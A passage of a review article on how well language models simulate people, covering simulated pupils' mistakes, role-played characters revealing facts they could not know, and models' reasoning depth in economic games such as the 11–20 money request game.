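To train the behaviour they wanted, the researchers then generated about 13,000 model replies in which the student changed its answer after targeted feedback and otherwise kept the wrong answer, argued or was confused. Fine-tuning on these replies raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.56 on the MalruleLib problems and by 0.25 on questions from Eedi. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 0.45 and 0.09.

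Reinforcement learning then brought further gains in most cases. After targeted feedback, the reward was 1 for a flip and −1 for no flip. After other feedback, it was −½ for a flip and ½ for no flip. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is two thirds of the selective flip score, so the training directly optimises that score. Models trained on one set of problems also improved on the other, which suggests that they learned more than the answers to particular questions. But they learned from replies that another model wrote to fit the researchers' idea of a good student, so they may behave more like that ideal than like real pupils.

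### Training on real students' work

Training on records of real students is the most direct way to reproduce their mistakes, but most students leave few records. In the collection of English learners' essays that *StudentSim* uses, half of the learners wrote three or fewer. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) gets around this shortage by looking for patterns in many pupils' answers and turning those patterns into personas for a model to play.

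StudentSim first fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-4B, on many students' records so that it learns which mistakes are common, then trains a copy further to adapt it to each student. For maths, the first stage used 23,400 records from 200 pupils, and the second used about 150 records from each of 15 other pupils. The researchers did the same for 30 chess players and 15 English learners.

They measured fidelity, which is how closely the simulator matches the student on new problems, and responsiveness, which is how often it reaches the corrected answer after reading a tutor's guidance. Fidelity is the share of identical moves in chess and identical answers in maths. In English writing, it depends on how closely the rate and types of error match across whole essays. The baseline is Maia-2 for chess and the untrained Qwen3-4B for maths and English writing.

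| | Fidelity: baseline | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.454 | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.513 | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.492 | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The chess result is the strongest evidence that the simulators learned about individuals. In one position, which the researchers picked as an illustration, three real players chose different moves. Each player's simulator picked that player's move, while Maia-2 picked the same move for all three. The simulators also predicted the players' moves better than Maia-2 on average over 5,000 new positions for each player.

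The maths result is weaker. StudentSim and GPT-5.4 differ in fidelity by under 3 points, with only 15 pupils. The score also counts correct and incorrect answers together. If a pupil gets 60% of the questions right, a simulator that always answers correctly will score 0.60 without reproducing any mistakes.

A more serious problem with responsiveness as a measure of faithfulness is that a simulator that always corrects itself gets a perfect score. Do and colleagues found that ordinary models tend to correct themselves whether or not the feedback fits the mistake. The measure also scores simulators against the correct response rather than what the student did next. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance, so there was no real reaction to compare with. The researchers chose the measure because a tutor can't learn from simulated students that ignore its guidance, which is a reason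 to want responsive students but doesn't make them realistic.

StudentSim was then used to train a chess tutor. The tutor explained a player's mistake, the simulated player chose a new move, and the tutor earned a reward if the move was better. Chess players rated the explanations without knowing which tutor wrote them. They found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of the explanations from the tutor trained with StudentSim, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player and 75.7% for one without this training.

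This doesn't show that a more faithful student produces a better tutor. The reward based on StudentSim also favoured the intended teaching style and penalised explanations that misdescribed the board, while the GPT-5.4 reward did neither. Those additions could explain much of the gain in accuracy. The experiment also used the model from the first stage of training rather than any of the individual simulators.

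### Several routes to the same mistake

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a wrong answer and generates different lines of reasoning that could lead to it. In one of its problems, Julia buys some plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and 12 are left. She bought 10, but the student's answer is 4. The student could have got 4 by subtracting both 5 and 3 from 12. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a student's reasoning, it worked out the correct answer, 10, and then subtracted 6 for no good reason, so it reached 4 without showing a misconception that leads there.

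To filter out such cases, the researchers hid the end of each line of reasoning and had a model continue it. If the reasoning contains the mistake, continuing it should lead to the same wrong answer. To find a model that would continue a mistake without fixing it, they first tested models on 587 worked solutions with errors, telling each to preserve the mistakes.

| Model | Reached the student's answer | Reached the correct answer | Reached another answer |
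|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 50.6% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable Claude model in the test, corrected the student most often, despite the instruction. Five examples of the task raised its share of student answers to only 25.7%. The much smaller Llama model did best because the researchers had fine-tuned it to continue flawed reasoning.

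Claude Sonnet 4 then generated 26,584 lines of reasoning. A second model, asked to judge as an experienced maths teacher, gave 67.3% of them the top score for realism, but only 42.9% led the fine-tuned Llama model to the intended wrong answer. Some of the others may have been sound, since the Llama model also failed on about 30% of the test solutions. After removing unrealistic, inconsistent and duplicate reasoning, the researchers had 3,453 lines for 1,848 wrong answers, about half of which had at least two different explanations.

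Developers can use this to build simulated pupils who reach the same wrong answer for different reasons. But GPT-3.5 wrote the student solutions in this dataset, so real pupils may not make the same mistakes. MalruleLib instead takes its misconceptions from research on real pupils, but its programs cover only known rules.

### What a final answer leaves out

A simulator that gives 45 for 561 − 526 matches both a pupil who forgets to reduce the next column and one who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. The difference matters for tutoring, because a reminder to reduce the tens after borrowing would help the first pupil but might make no sense to the second, who never borrows.

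These two methods give the same answer only when the digits in each column that needs borrowing differ by exactly 5, as 1 and 6 do here, so a test that avoids such pairs can distinguish them by final answers alone. But researchers can design such a test only for methods they already know, and early diagnostic programs couldn't explain the answers of about half the children they analysed.

Asking for the working gives more information. The models that Chen and colleagues tested predicted a student's next answer 6 points more accurately when they were given the steps. But a model can also write convincing steps after choosing its answer, so the steps don't prove how it got there. Even when the steps lead naturally to the wrong answer, we can't tell from them how the simulated pupil will react to teaching. Several of the models in Do and colleagues' study explained a misconception well and then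 dropped it after any correction.

To check a simulated student's working and reactions together, researchers need records of real pupils who show their reasoning and then respond to a teacher. The Eedi conversations come closest, but a typical message is about four words long, so they contain little reasoning to compare.

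## Can models leave out what a character does not know?

A simulated pupil who uses an expert's shortcut draws on knowledge the pupil doesn't have. People make a similar mistake when they reason about someone who knows less, because they find it hard to set their own knowledge aside. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge.

### The curse in people

The name comes from Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, who credit Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They should have ignored the actual earnings, but their guesses drifted towards them. The researchers measured the drift as:

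w = (guess − average prediction) / (actual earnings − average prediction)

Suppose the first group predicted $3.00 a share, the company earned $4.00, and an informed student guesses that the prediction was $3.40. Then w is 0.4. A student who ignored the earnings would have a w of 0, and one who assumed everyone knew them would have a w of 1.

The informed students' average fell between these values, although they earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Telling them the right answer after every guess did not reduce this bias. The bias was about half as large among students who traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions.

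Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, looked for the same bias in adults. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges the containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants rated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container an average of 34%, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved the violin.

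The effect is probably smaller than this suggests. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with a total of 3,074 people. Their combined estimate of the effect was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In their largest experiment, knowing the violin's location raised the rating of the red container from 17% to 22%. They doubt that an effect this small matters much in everyday life.

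Young children show the bias more strongly. In *Children Are Cursed* (2003), Birch and Bloom tested three- to five-year-olds and found a larger bias in the younger children. The bias appeared only when the child knew more than the other person.

### Why role-playing models are exposed to it

A language model predicts from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Games and social simulations often record who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, then pass this record to a model that plays one of the characters. If two strangers talk in Spanish near a character who doesn't speak it, the model still receives their words and can translate them. To play the character faithfully, the model has to reply as if it didn't understand them.

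A model can make three kinds of error when simulating a character with limited knowledge, and each needs a different remedy. It can repeat something from the scene that the character never heard or understood. It can use facts from its training that the character would not know because of their era, age or education. Or it can correctly identify what the character believes but still mispredict what the character will do.

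### Overhearing a language the character doesn't speak

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who built the chess model Allie) tests whether models repeat things their characters could not have heard or understood. In the main scenes, a video game character is present when someone says where an object is. The speech is either in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which the character doesn't know, or in English that the scene description marks as inaudible to the character. A companion then asks the character about it.

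A model might name the right place by luck, so each scene has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs. In one pair from the study's shorter scenes, the hidden sentence is "The glove is in the church" in one version and "The broom is in the stairwell" in the other. A reply counts as using a version's fact if it names the object or the place. Zhang subtracts the share of replies that name the twin's fact from the share that name their own:

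leakage = share naming their own scene's fact − share naming the twin's fact

If 70% of replies name the fact from their own scene and 3% name the fact from the twin scene, the leakage is 67 percentage points. A model that guesses without using the hidden sentence should score about zero. Two annotators labelled samples of the replies by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring in 773 of 782 cases.

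Across 11 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), leakage averaged 67 points when the speech was in a language the character did not know and 72 points when the character could not hear it. Replacing the speech with noise reduced the share of replies naming the fact to 0.3%, so the models were getting the fact from the speech. Leakage was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

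The models mostly identified correctly that their characters couldn't understand the speech. Zhang showed them the same scene outside the role-play and asked whether the character could understand it. Ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes, but leakage was still 68 points on the scenes they judged correctly. In one reply, the character mentions an envelope and then adds, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." For inaudible speech, two of the models often misread the scene description, which explains part of their leakage.

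The basic scene description only listed the languages the character knew. Adding a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language being spoken lowered leakage by 33 points, but about half of it remained. Larger models in the same family often leaked more. Leakage rose from 14 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 83 points in a version with about 11 times as many parameters, perhaps partly because the smallest model understood less of the speech.

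In a second set of scenes, with invented characters, the models also leaked actions the character couldn't see (61 points) and private messages sent to someone else (72 points). The hidden facts affected what characters did as well as what they said. When four of the models chose which of two places the character would search, switching the hidden location to the other place made them pick that place 49–63 points more often.

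Zhang then asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. This should have helped if models leaked because they had trouble taking on a role, but leakage fell only from 82 to 76 points for unknown languages and from 87 to 81 points for inaudible speech. An author knows everything in the scene but still has to decide what each character can say, and the models were almost as bad at this as at role-play.

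Letting the models reason before they answered made little difference for most. The main exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18 points for inaudible speech. GLM-4.7-Flash leaked more with reasoning when the speech was in a language the character didn't know. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but its reply still revealed where the wallet was.

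### Changing the layout of the scene

Most of the commercial models Zhang tested withheld the hidden facts, although some did so only in certain formats. The table shows leakage, in percentage points, when the companion asked what was said. The last two columns show results for the shorter scenes, first in their own format and then with the instructions, character description, layout and question from the main scenes.

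| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech | Short scenes, inaudible speech | Short scenes in the main format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

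The commercial models did not achieve this by refusing to talk about what they had heard, since they reported the speech at least 99% of the time when the character could hear and understand it. All of them ran on their lowest reasoning setting. With high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5's leakage for languages the character did not know fell from 26 to 3 points.

Two open-weight models also looked reliable in the short scenes, but a single change of format made each one unreliable. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description, and from 0 to 96 points on a new set of scenes. Qwen3.8-27B was much less sensitive to the layout, but went from 9 to 68 points when Zhang changed only the character description. A developer who tested either model in one format could therefore be badly wrong about how it would behave in another.

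### Filtering what the model sees

A model can't repeat the hidden sentence if it never receives it. Zhang compared several ways of limiting what the model used, and tested each on scenes where the character could perceive the event and scenes where it couldn't. The table averages results for six open-weight models over speech, actions and messages.

| What the model worked from | Leakage of hidden facts (points) | Replies using facts the character did know |
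|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | 48 | 89% |
| The whole scene and a written rule about access | 31 | 96% |
| A version of the scene that the model filtered itself | 19 | 73% |
| The scene with hidden events deleted by software | 0 | 87% |
| Only what the character could perceive, selected by software | 0 | 87% |

When models did the filtering, they removed too much. One model reduced a line of Japanese to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the simulated character spoke Japanese. Another prompt, which asked the model to list what the character could perceive before answering, cut leakage in the main scenes by 65%. But some models put the hidden facts in the list. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 91% of its lists when the character did not know the language.

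The methods in the last two rows look the same in the table, but they treat partly visible events differently. If the software deletes a hidden action, the character has nothing to report. The last method replaces the action with what the character would have noticed, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In the new scenes, four models mentioned the visible part of the event in all of their replies with this method, but in only 32% of replies when the software deleted the event.

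This filter needs an accurate record of what each character can perceive. A game already keeps one, but someone who pastes a short story into a chatbot usually doesn't have one. Zhang's scenes are short and contain one hidden fact each. Keeping such a record would be harder for a long story with many characters. Zhang describes a similar system for novels, ReverieMem, which records which characters can see each fact and retrieves only the facts the speaking character can see.

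### Facts that no filter can remove

A filter works on the model's input, but a character can also reveal something the model learned in training. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six models to play historical characters. They first asked whether the character knew of a thing or person from a later time or a different story, such as a smartphone. In a separate conversation, they asked a factual question about that thing or person, with five possible answers, including "I cannot answer that question."

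For example, a model playing Shakespeare might say that he doesn't know Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*, and then correctly answer that an orphanage custodian named Mr. Shaibel taught her to play. The table shows how often four of the models said that the character didn't know and then answered anyway. The last column counts only the cases where the answer was correct.

| Model | Modern things | People from other times or stories | People from other times or stories, true answer |
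|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 60.9% | 33% |

Newer models rarely let a historical character talk as if he owned a smartphone, but they often answered questions about specific people that the character couldn't have answered. Han and colleagues conclude that models fail to suppress facts they know. That conclusion fits GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash well but not GPT-4o, whose main problem was failing to admit the character's ignorance. It usually chose a false answer when it should have said it couldn't answer. The true answer was always among the options, which may have made it easier to reveal than in ordinary conversation.

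Han and colleagues then put both questions in one conversation. GPT-4o first said whether Shakespeare knew of Beth Harmon, and was then asked the question about her. The share of questions it correctly declined to answer rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. The researchers note that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "no". Even if so, a user could prompt a model to state the limits of the character's knowledge first.

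Developers have also tried training models to show ignorance. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained separate copies of LLaMA 7B, an early open model, to play nine characters, including Beethoven and Julius Caesar. Another model wrote the training scenes from each character's biography. Some were protective scenes, in which someone keeps asking the character about things he or she couldn't know, and the character is confused. For example, an ancient Roman should be baffled by a request to write Python code. The researchers called answers that reveal knowledge the character shouldn't have "character hallucination". They reported that a small number of protective scenes was enough for the models to show ignorance on new questions too.

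The method was an early step and needed a separately trained model for each character. It also works best when there is a clear line between what the character knows and doesn't know. A Roman knows nothing about Python, but a ten-year-old knows some things about decimals and misunderstands others. Nobody can filter the rules of decimals out of a model's training, and a simulated pupil who was confused by every question about decimals would be as unrealistic as one who answered them all correctly.

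### Knowing what someone believes but not what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found that models can judge a character's knowledge correctly and still fail to use that judgement. The researchers wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. They asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

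In the 2026 conference version of the paper, GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness correctly, but only 64.4% of those about what the character would do and 40.0% of those about whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o scored 95.6%, 49.5% and 15.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so a score far below that means the model usually made the same mistake, which in this test was to answer as if Mary had known about the mould. The wording of the last question may explain part of its low scores, since "reasonable" could also mean that buying the chips was a good idea given all the facts.

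Asking models to think step by step did not reliably solve the problem. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in the toolbox she is carrying, and her neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, which the neighbour couldn't see. Reminding models of their own answer about what the character knew worked much better. It raised accuracy at predicting what the character would do from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o still got most of the questions about reasonableness wrong.

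To simulate Mary alone, a developer could leave the mould out of the prompt, and the model would probably predict that she pays. That isn't possible when the user wants the model to explain or judge her behaviour, because the model has to consider both the mould and Mary's ignorance of it.

### Is this the same bias that people have?

Zhang calls the models' failure a curse of knowledge because extra information affects answers it shouldn't, as it does in people. But the evidence that models and people share this bias is weak.

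In Birch and Bloom's study, adults who knew where the violin was shifted their ratings by 5 to 11 points. Zhang's four models shifted their choice of where to search by 49 to 63 points. Zhang's range compares two opposite locations, so the shift from knowing nothing would be about half as large if the effect is symmetrical, which is still more than twice what Birch and Bloom found. GPT-6 Sol, however, barely leaked. The effect varies so much with training, model and format that no single figure describes how strong the curse is in language models.

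The effect of format is also a reason to doubt that the cause is the same. Gemma-4-31B went from never leaking inaudible speech to nearly always leaking it because the scene was laid out differently. The layout shouldn't alter what a reader believes the character can hear, and Gemma's answers about what characters could hear were almost always correct in both formats.

However, people can also state a character's limits and then ignore them. The adults in the violin experiment had read that Vicki was out of the room and could presumably have said so, but their own knowledge still influenced their ratings.

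Zhang suggests that models leak what a character doesn't know because of the text they read in training. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that characters fail to notice, so a model that continues a scene with all of this information in view is following a familiar pattern. This would explain why models leaked nearly as much when writing as the author as they did in role-play. On this account, the model is predicting text written from an all-seeing position, rather than misjudging a less informed mind as people do.

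Another possible explanation is that developers train assistants to answer questions from the information in the prompt, and the companion's question, "What did they say?", has an answer there. Leakage was highest when the companion asked exactly that. But it was still about 50 points when the question didn't ask for the content, so a habit of answering questions can't explain all of it. Zhang measured only what the models wrote, not their internal states, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right. Running the same scenes on a model before and after post-training would help.

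The comparison with people affects how researchers should score a simulation. A character who speaks no Spanish can't reveal what a Spanish sentence meant, so a model playing that character should leak nothing, however biased people may be. But a model playing a participant in the violin experiment should show the participants' bias and give the red container a few more points when it has been told the violin is there, because a model without that bias would be more rational than the people it simulates.

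Zhang's study doesn't compare the models with human role-players. Researchers could give the same scene descriptions to actors who understand Spanish and ask them to improvise the character's reply. If the actors rarely revealed where the mirror or the glove was, it would be hard to attribute the models' leakage to the bias that people have.

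## Do models reason as imperfectly as people in economic games?

Bounded rationality is economists' term for making decisions with limited time, information and attention. They have turned some of these limits into formulas, so researchers can calculate what a player who thinks only a step or two ahead would do and compare that with what simulated players do. Level-k reasoning describes systematic errors that people make when they stop reasoning too early, and quantal response describes errors more like random slips.

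The usual example of level-k reasoning is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33 and picks 22. In general, a level-k player guesses:

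s_k = (2/3)^k × 50

The guesses shrink towards 0, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own guess. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), most people stop at level 1 or 2. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) also describes a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player expects a mixture of lower levels. If a level-2 player thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, the player expects an average of 40 and guesses 27.

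In quantal response, players usually pick good options but sometimes pick worse ones. The probability of choosing action a, which has payoff u(a), is:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)), summed over every available action b

The number λ sets how closely choices follow payoffs. Suppose one option is worth $5 and another $3. With λ at 0, the player picks at random. At 0.5, the player takes the better option 73% of the time, and at 2, 98% of the time. If the gap were $6 instead of $2, a player with λ at 0.5 would take the better option 95% of the time, so mistakes that lose more money are rarer. By contrast, a chess engine that plays a random move one time in five is just as likely to do so when a mistake would be serious.

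### Choices that only look like mistakes

A player can depart from the equilibrium without making a mistake. If the average guess in the two-thirds game is 37, the winning number is about 25, and someone who guesses 0, the equilibrium, will lose. Someone who guesses 25 may have reasoned perfectly and known that other people wouldn't, or may be a limited reasoner.

When only two players try to guess two thirds of the average, the lower guess always wins. For example, if they pick 20 and 50, two thirds of the average is about 23, which is closer to 20. Nobody can beat a guess of 0, so a higher guess is a mistake, even for a player who correctly expects the opponent to guess high. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) used this version, with the rules reworded to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4o and Claude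 3.5 Haiku played as first-year students who had never studied game theory and as professors who specialise in it.

Preferences can also look like errors. In the ultimatum game, which Aher and colleagues simulated, people often reject $2 out of $10 and leave with nothing. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give a simple formula for the satisfaction of someone who dislikes unequal outcomes:

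u = own money − |own money − other player's money|

If this person accepts $2, the other player keeps $8, and u is 2 − 6 = −4. Rejecting the offer gives both players nothing, so u is 0 and rejection is the better choice. The same person would accept $4 (4 − 2 = 2) but not $3 (3 − 4 = −1). Rejecting would be an error only if it went against what the person wanted, for instance because they had misread the rules. A model that always accepts $2 is therefore portraying someone with different values rather than correcting a mistake.

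The person making the offer can be generous because they prefer a fair split or because they expect a low offer to be refused. Suppose two players are splitting $10, and 90% of responders accept $4 while 30% accept $2. A proposer who cares only about money will earn $5.40 on average by offering $4 (0.9 × 6) and $2.40 by offering $2 (0.3 × 8). In a related experiment, the dictator game, the other player can't refuse, so a generous split is better evidence of a preference for fairness.

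### What people choose in the 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which each choice reveals how many steps of reasoning a player has taken. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and both receive what they ask for. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The natural starting point is 20, the level-1 choice is 19, the level-2 choice is 18, and so on. The researchers argue that fairness shouldn't affect anyone's choice because the bonus doesn't come out of the other player's money.

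The human players were 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last row of the table shows what each request would earn on average against them.

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4% | 0% | 3% | 6% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
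| Average earnings | 11.0 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

In equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average, so nobody has a reason to switch. The students instead bunched at 17 and 18. Most of those who chose 17, 18 or 19 explained their choice as a series of steps, while those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed.

The best request against these students was 17, and a third of them chose it, although they took only three steps of reasoning. Noise alone can't explain the pattern. A request of 16 earned more than 18, so players who knew the odds and followed the quantal response formula would choose 16 more often, but the students chose 18 five times as often as 16.

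A distribution of choices close to equilibrium doesn't by itself show deep reasoning. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found that people's choices moved closer to equilibrium when they had to hurry, though the researchers say this may be a coincidence.

### Models that nearly always ask for 19

In early 2024, Gao, Burtch and colleagues gave the game to eight models, 1,000 times each, in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. They chose it because it is less famous than the two-thirds game, so models were less likely to have memorised the results. GPT-4 asked for 19 essentially every time, and most of the other advanced models settled on 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's choices were more scattered than people's.

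Only 12% of the students asked for 19, and a player in equilibrium would do so 10% of the time, so the models were not drifting towards either the students' choices or equilibrium play. Comparing earnings alone would miss this difference, because a player who always asked for 19 would earn an average of 20.2 shekels against the students, who earned 20.3 against one another.

The basic prompt gave only the rules, so this test mostly measured how models play as themselves. Gao and colleagues also told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to act as a human player or as a rational player. GPT-4 still asked for 19 under both instructions. GPT-3.5 averaged 15.27 as a human and 15.26 as a rational player, so the word "human" did not lead it to reason less deeply. They also gave models the demographic details of 143 Americans who had played the game, but this did not make the answers more varied or more human. Translating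 the rules into Chinese changed GPT-4's answer from 19 to 20.

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the students' choices. Gao and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the largest possible divergence is 0.69. The rows for random and equilibrium play can be calculated from the percentages in the previous table.

| Player | Divergence from the students |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.015 |
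| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.030 |
| GPT-4, with the original paper to consult | 0.128 |
| Random choice from 11 to 20 | 0.137 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.166 |
| Centaur | 0.201 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.417 |
| GPT-4, as itself or as a human player | 0.503 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.563 |

Picking a number at random would have come closer to the students' results than any approach that did not use those results. This includes Centaur, even though its developers trained it on people's choices in many other experiments.

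Some of the models' errors were also unlike people's. When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, Claude 3 Opus's explanations sometimes reversed the rule, so that a request of 20 would win the bonus if the other player asked for 19. GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes gave 12, 15 or 16 as the request with the highest possible payoff. These look like misreadings of the game, whereas the students who chose low numbers mostly said they were guessing. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one. GPT-4's explanation for choosing 19 was a dislike of losses, yet it made the same choice in a version of the game where the cost of asking for less than 20 was fixed.

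People did respond to that change. Of the students who played the fixed-cost version, 40% asked for 19 and only 9% asked for 17. GPT-4's constant answer therefore matched more people in this version, even though it behaved no more like a person.

The models' answers also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the test with the same prompt in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from nearly always asking for 20 to nearly always asking for 19.

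### Copying examples or learning a rule

Gao and colleagues showed the models three sample answers with reasons. The answers were 18, 19 and 20 in some prompts and 11, 12 and 13 in others, and the models' choices generally clustered around the numbers they had seen. The researchers compare this to people in experiments who guess what the experimenter wants and then do it.

Fine-tuning worked much better. After GPT-4o was trained on all 108 choices, with reasons reconstructed from the paper, its choices were no longer statistically distinguishable from the students' (p = 0.34). But the test used the same game, so the result shows only that the model could reproduce a distribution it had learned, not how it would play a different game.

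Manning and Horton tested this. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs. They then wrote ten prompts, most of which described a depth of reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." A program searched for the mixture of prompts that best matched the students' choices. The resulting mixture gave 47% of the weight to the prompt quoted above, 34% to one covering levels 0 to 5, 11% to one for picking low numbers at random, and nearly all the rest to one for taking the safest option. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the students' choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

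The researchers also tried ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number. The best mixture of these matched the students perfectly, because the researchers could set the share of each number. But it did worse than plain GPT-4o on two variants of the game, because the simulated players kept choosing the same numbers after the rules changed. The mixture of reasoning levels adapted, and reduced the divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 on one variant and from 0.95 to 0.28 on the other.

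In a larger test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games from a set of 883,320 that they had generated by varying the rules, and paid 4,500 people to play them. The mixture, which they had built months earlier, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium prediction did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. These ratios only compare predictors, so they don't show how closely the mixture matched people.

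So GPT-4o could play a shallow reasoner when told how many steps to take, but it did not produce a realistic mix of shallow reasoners by itself. The researchers needed human data to find the right mix, which also varies between groups of people. In a version of the game with numbers from 1 to 10, online participants most often chose 8, while the Tel Aviv students most often chose the equivalent of 7. In two of the four new games that Manning and Horton ran with the online participants, the simulated players predicted the participants' choices better than the students' data did.

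### Deeper than people in one game, shallower in another

In the two-thirds game, capable models err in the opposite direction, towards equilibrium. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarises a comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), in which frontier models guessed about 18 and people about 37. The winning number against those people would be about 25, so a guess of 18 is too low but closer than the average person's guess.

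A model with a fixed depth of reasoning should not take more steps than people in one game and fewer in the other. Memory may explain part of the difference. When Gao and colleagues asked models to recite the rules of the two games, the models got the two-thirds game right in 75–100% of attempts and the 11–20 game almost never. A model that has read many discussions of the two-thirds game will have seen the advice to keep reasoning downwards. But a guess of 18 is not the textbook solution of 0, so the models aren't simply reciting the solution.

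All the 11–20 results here come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models that reason at length may choose differently, and some will have been trained on text about the game, as Gao and colleagues anticipated.

### Cooperation that doesn't fade

Teo also tested repeated play, using a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, players receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. A player who contributes one token loses 0.6, but the group gains 0.6. Players who care only about their own money should contribute nothing, but people typically start by giving about half their tokens and then slowly give less.

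That decline need not be a mistake. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, and give less when they see others giving less. If each player gave 90% of the others' average contribution in the previous round, contributions would fall from 10 tokens in the first round to about 4 in the last (10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9). So the decline can result from a preference for fairness combined with a reasonable response to other players.

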